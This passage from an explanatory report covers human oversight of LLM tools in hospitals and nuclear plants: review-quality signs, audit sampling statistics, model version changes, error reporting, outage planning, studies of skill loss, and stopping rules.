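| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves a 600-word summary in 20 seconds, although reading it takes about two and a half minutes | The doctor read it earlier in a preview window | Watch some reviews and check how the software records time |
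| Reviewers change almost none of the drafts | The drafts contain almost no errors | Have auditors count the errors in a sample of drafts before review |
| Reviewers miss planted errors | The errors were trivial, or the reviewers had bad luck | Have experts rate the errors beforehand, and plant more of them |
| A reviewer approves 20 drafts in the last five minutes of a shift | The reviewer read them during the day and signed them together | Check when the reviewer opened each draft |
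| The screening committee never changes the software's labels | The labels are right | Have people classify some reports without seeing the labels |

The edit rate is much more informative when the hospital also knows the error rate. If auditors find serious errors in 5% of drafts and reviewers change only 1% of drafts, at least 4% of drafts go out with a serious error.

A few planted errors are a poor measure of an individual reviewer, because someone who normally catches 80% still has about a 26% chance of missing two or more out of five. Combining the results for a whole team is better. The software must also stop every planted error from reaching a patient or a work package, for example by blocking the draft as soon as the reviewer signs it.

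Managers shouldn't turn these signs into targets. If they require three minutes per draft, some doctors will leave a draft open for three minutes without reading it. *Augmentation or erosion* proposes tracking how often clinicians overrule the AI and how well they work without it, but acknowledges that nobody has validated these measures as safety indicators.

### What an audit can find

When software closes reports that nobody reads, the plant has no reviewer to monitor and depends on audits. If a company's software closes 33,000 condition reports a year unread, about as many as in the case described by Nuclearn's investor, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 33 wrong closures a year.

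A random audit of 5% covers 1,650 reports and contains 1.65 wrong closures on average. The chance that it contains none is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.19

The company therefore has roughly a 19% chance of a clean audit in a year with 33 wrong closures. Even after a clean audit, the true number could be about 60 by the 3/n rule.

The table shows the effect of a larger audit, and of concentrating the same effort on safety equipment. The last row assumes that 3,300 of the reports concern safety equipment and include 20 of the 33 wrong closures. The company audits 1,320 of those reports and 330 of the rest.

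| Audit | Reports read | Time at 15 minutes each | Wrong closures in the sample, on average | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 1,650 | 413 hours | 1.65 | 19% |
| Random 10% | 3,300 | 825 hours | 3.3 | 4% |
| Random 20% | 6,600 | 1,650 hours | 6.6 | 0.1% |
| 5%, weighted towards safety equipment | 1,650 | 413 hours | 8.1 | Less than 0.1% |

The weighted audit finds about five times as many wrong closures as the random one for the same effort, and those are probably more serious. But it has about an 87% chance of missing all 13 wrong closures among the other reports. One of those could be a leak on the feedwater pump that the worker described only as "oil on floor".

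The company also has to weight the two samples differently, because each wrong closure in the safety sample represents 2.5 in that group, and each one in the other sample represents 90. If the company applied the overall error rate in the sample to all 33,000 reports, it would estimate about 160 wrong closures, nearly five times the true number.

All of these figures are correct only if auditors recognise every wrong closure. If they recognise only half, the chance that the random 5% audit finds nothing rises from 19% to 44%. Auditors should therefore judge each report before they see what the software did with it.

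### New model versions and different text

An audit is also slow to detect a sudden change. Spread over the year, the 5% audit covers about 138 reports a month. If a new model version made ten times as many mistakes, the software would wrongly close about 28 reports in the first month, and that month's audit would have a 25% chance of including none of them.

Testing the new version before using it is much faster. The company could run both versions on last month's 2,750 reports and have people read only the reports where the two versions disagree. This would show what the change made better or worse, though not the mistakes that both versions make. The contract should require the supplier to announce changes and keep the old version available in case the new one is worse.

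Before their main study of transcription, Nolan and Burke tried three products on the same two consultations. NotebookLM's errors amounted to 4.0% of the words spoken, AssemblyAI's to 10.4% and Otter.ai's to 18.5%. A hospital that switched products could therefore get several times as many errors from the same recordings.

Published results are of limited help if they don't identify the software version tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 27% of 131 studies of software for analysing eye images identified the version. A hospital buying an LLM should also check whether studies of it identify the version tested.

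Performance can also change when the model stays the same. In Nolan and Burke's main study, NotebookLM got 2.3% of the words wrong in consultations with one actor and 4.1% with another. In a nuclear example from the IAEA, a model that ranks condition reports becomes less accurate as staff leave and their replacements write differently. The IAEA adds that a decline may be harder to detect in text than in instrument readings.

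A plant can detect a change in the model by rerunning it on a fixed set of old reports, but this won't reveal a change in how people write reports. To detect that, the plant should have experts classify some new reports every few months, and immediately after a larger change, such as when it introduces a new reporting form or gives workers an LLM to help them write reports.

### Reporting and investigating errors

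Even with good audits, staff will find some errors first, so they need a way to report them. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG), shows what can happen without one. The department, which runs a national health system, gave staff two general-purpose chat tools that they could use with patient information. Of 135 instructions staff had shared with colleagues, 79 were clinical, and most of the clinical ones VA OIG sampled were for drafting notes or summarising care.

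The department had no specific way to report AI errors and did not label the notes AI had written. If a doctor found an invented drug in one note, nobody could search for other notes produced the same way. VA OIG (2026) had warned earlier that this prevented a feedback loop and made patterns hard to detect.

The department had classified its ambient scribe as high-impact, which meant testing it before use and providing human oversight. It hadn't done the same for the chat tools, although staff used them for similar work. Its leaders compared the chat tools to search engines, which makes sense for a tool that finds a guideline but not for one that writes part of a patient's record. VA OIG reports that the department has since begun adapting its safety reporting system to include AI-related events.

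To investigate an error, a hospital needs the model version, the instruction and documents the model received, its original draft and the reviewer's changes. Investigators should ask why the model made the error, why the reviewer missed it and which other documents might contain it, instead of just concluding that the doctor should have noticed.

Reviewers should also report serious errors they catch, ideally with a single click, because the same error may get past a colleague. The number of reports may rise simply because reporting has become easier, so it isn't a measure of the error rate.

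Workers at a nuclear plant can use the existing corrective action programme to write a condition report about a mistake by the screening software. A person should always screen these reports, because the software might otherwise close a report about its own mistake as minor.

### Working through an outage

Staff also need to be able to work when the model is unavailable. The IAEA warns that attackers can overload an AI system with requests, and that a plant may be unable to add capacity quickly because many systems need specialised hardware. Network faults and supplier outages also make the model unavailable.

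The earlier queueing example shows how an outage can affect a hospital. Demand had risen to 18 documents an hour because the model made drafts easy to produce. The doctor could review 20 drafts an hour but write only 12 documents an hour without the model. In a four-hour outage, the doctor falls 24 documents further behind. After the model returns, the doctor reduces the backlog by only two documents an hour, so clearing those 24 takes another 12 hours.

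The doctor can keep up if the hospital temporarily goes back to the 10 documents an hour it produced before it had the model. The hospital's outage plan should therefore list the documents that staff can postpone. A plant's plan should list which condition reports to read first and who will help the screening committee. Hospitals and plants should both practise the manual process, because people who started work after the model arrived may never have used it.

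Switching to another supplier's model during the outage means using an untested model while everyone is busy. If the hospital intends to rely on a substitute, it should test that model in advance.

### Do people lose the skill?

The most direct evidence that professionals may lose skill comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

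The researchers didn't randomly assign the examinations, so differences between the patients or another change over those months could explain some of the fall. The study also can't show whether any loss was permanent.

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. After adjustment for differences between the doctors, the rates before and after were about the same. Experienced doctors' rates hardly changed (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%).

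The Norwegian result is weaker evidence about beginners, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the result is consistent with a modest loss, but a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after the AI is removed. If so, the damage would not be permanent, but it would still matter during an outage. When a hospital's LLM fails, its doctors, like the Polish doctors, have been using AI until then and have had no time to recover.

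Neither study shows how much skill people lose when an LLM writes their documents. In colonoscopy, the doctor still does the whole examination and can check a mark on the screen at a glance. The loss could be larger with an LLM, because it does most of the writing, or smaller, because doctors practise the underlying reasoning whenever they talk to patients or colleagues. The colonoscopy results are a good reason to measure skill in text work, but not a basis for estimating how much of it is lost.

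Studies of essays, mathematics and programming are closer to text work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 school students. Those with a GPT-4 maths tutor did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. In another trial, with 211 participants, people who had access to an AI assistant later scored higher without it. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked it to explain concepts, and those who had it write text lost their gains when it was taken away.

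Good work with AI can also make someone seem more capable than they are alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker to begin with. Even so, their results with AI overstated how well they later did without it.

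None of these studies followed doctors writing discharge summaries or engineers screening condition reports. A hospital or plant should also decide which skills it needs to preserve. It may not matter if doctors get slower at typing summaries, as long as they can still find a missing drug plan and manage during an outage.

### Keep some work manual and train newcomers

The simplest precaution is to have staff do some of the work without the model. A junior doctor responsible for five discharge summaries a day could write one of them from scratch. In the Kyoto trial, the model saved an average of 59 seconds per summary, so this would take about an extra minute a day.

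In a plant, screeners can practise their own judgement while checking the software if they classify the 1,650 audited reports without seeing its labels.

New screeners need more than occasional practice, because they used to learn what a serious report looks like by reading hundreds of minor ones. If the software handles the minor reports, new screeners see mostly difficult cases without knowing what a normal one looks like. Armstrong and Shah recommend designing jobs so that people can learn and move on to other work. A plant could have new screeners classify a mix of old reports on their own and then discuss their answers with an experienced screener.

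AI can help with this training. In a trial described by Fan, 968 participants practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them, and most of the abilities measured improved substantially. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better. That study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so it is weak evidence, but still a reason not to ban AI from training. A junior doctor could write a summary first and then ask an LLM what is missing.

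Newcomers should still take some tests without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site and found that stronger signs of AI reliance went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to two elite contests. The researchers inferred AI use from patterns in the users' activity, so the study doesn't prove that AI slowed anyone down. But they point out that two people can produce the same work with AI and differ greatly in what they have learned.

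### Rules for stopping

A hospital or plant should decide before release which results would make it stop. Later, when managers have already spent the savings, it will be tempting to treat each bad result as an exception. The rules might look like this, with limits that suit the work:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| A model's error gets past review and seriously harms a patient or disables safety equipment | Stop using the tool for that type of document until investigators find the cause |
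| Reviewers catch fewer than 60 of 100 planted severe errors | Have people write these documents until a changed review passes the test |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Return to a silent trial |
| An audit finds more wrong closures than the agreed limit | Have people read every report again |
| Staff can't keep up with urgent work during an outage drill | Stop releasing the tool to new units and restore manual practice |

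A problem with an AI system doesn't always require stopping it completely. The IAEA suggests that if tests show that a system is unreliable under certain conditions, the plant can block it from operating under those conditions or tell staff to take over. For example, screening software that is unreliable on reports about pumps could keep sorting reports about office furniture.

The number of wrong closures at which a company should stop depends on the size of its audit. In the example with 33 wrong closures a year, the company might stop if it found five or more in a random 5% audit. This limit would cause a false alarm in about 3% of years, but if the number of wrong closures tripled, the audit would reach the limit only 55% of the time. With a 20% audit and a limit of 13, false alarms would occur in about 2% of years, and the company would detect a tripling 96% of the time. A company that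 can't do the larger audit has to accept more false alarms or a greater risk of missing the change.

Stopping also requires enough people to take over. Reading 33,000 reports a year at 15 minutes each takes about 690 hours a month, the work of about four full-time employees. If the company has already cut those jobs and has nobody else who can screen reports, it will probably keep the software running even if its rules require it to stop.
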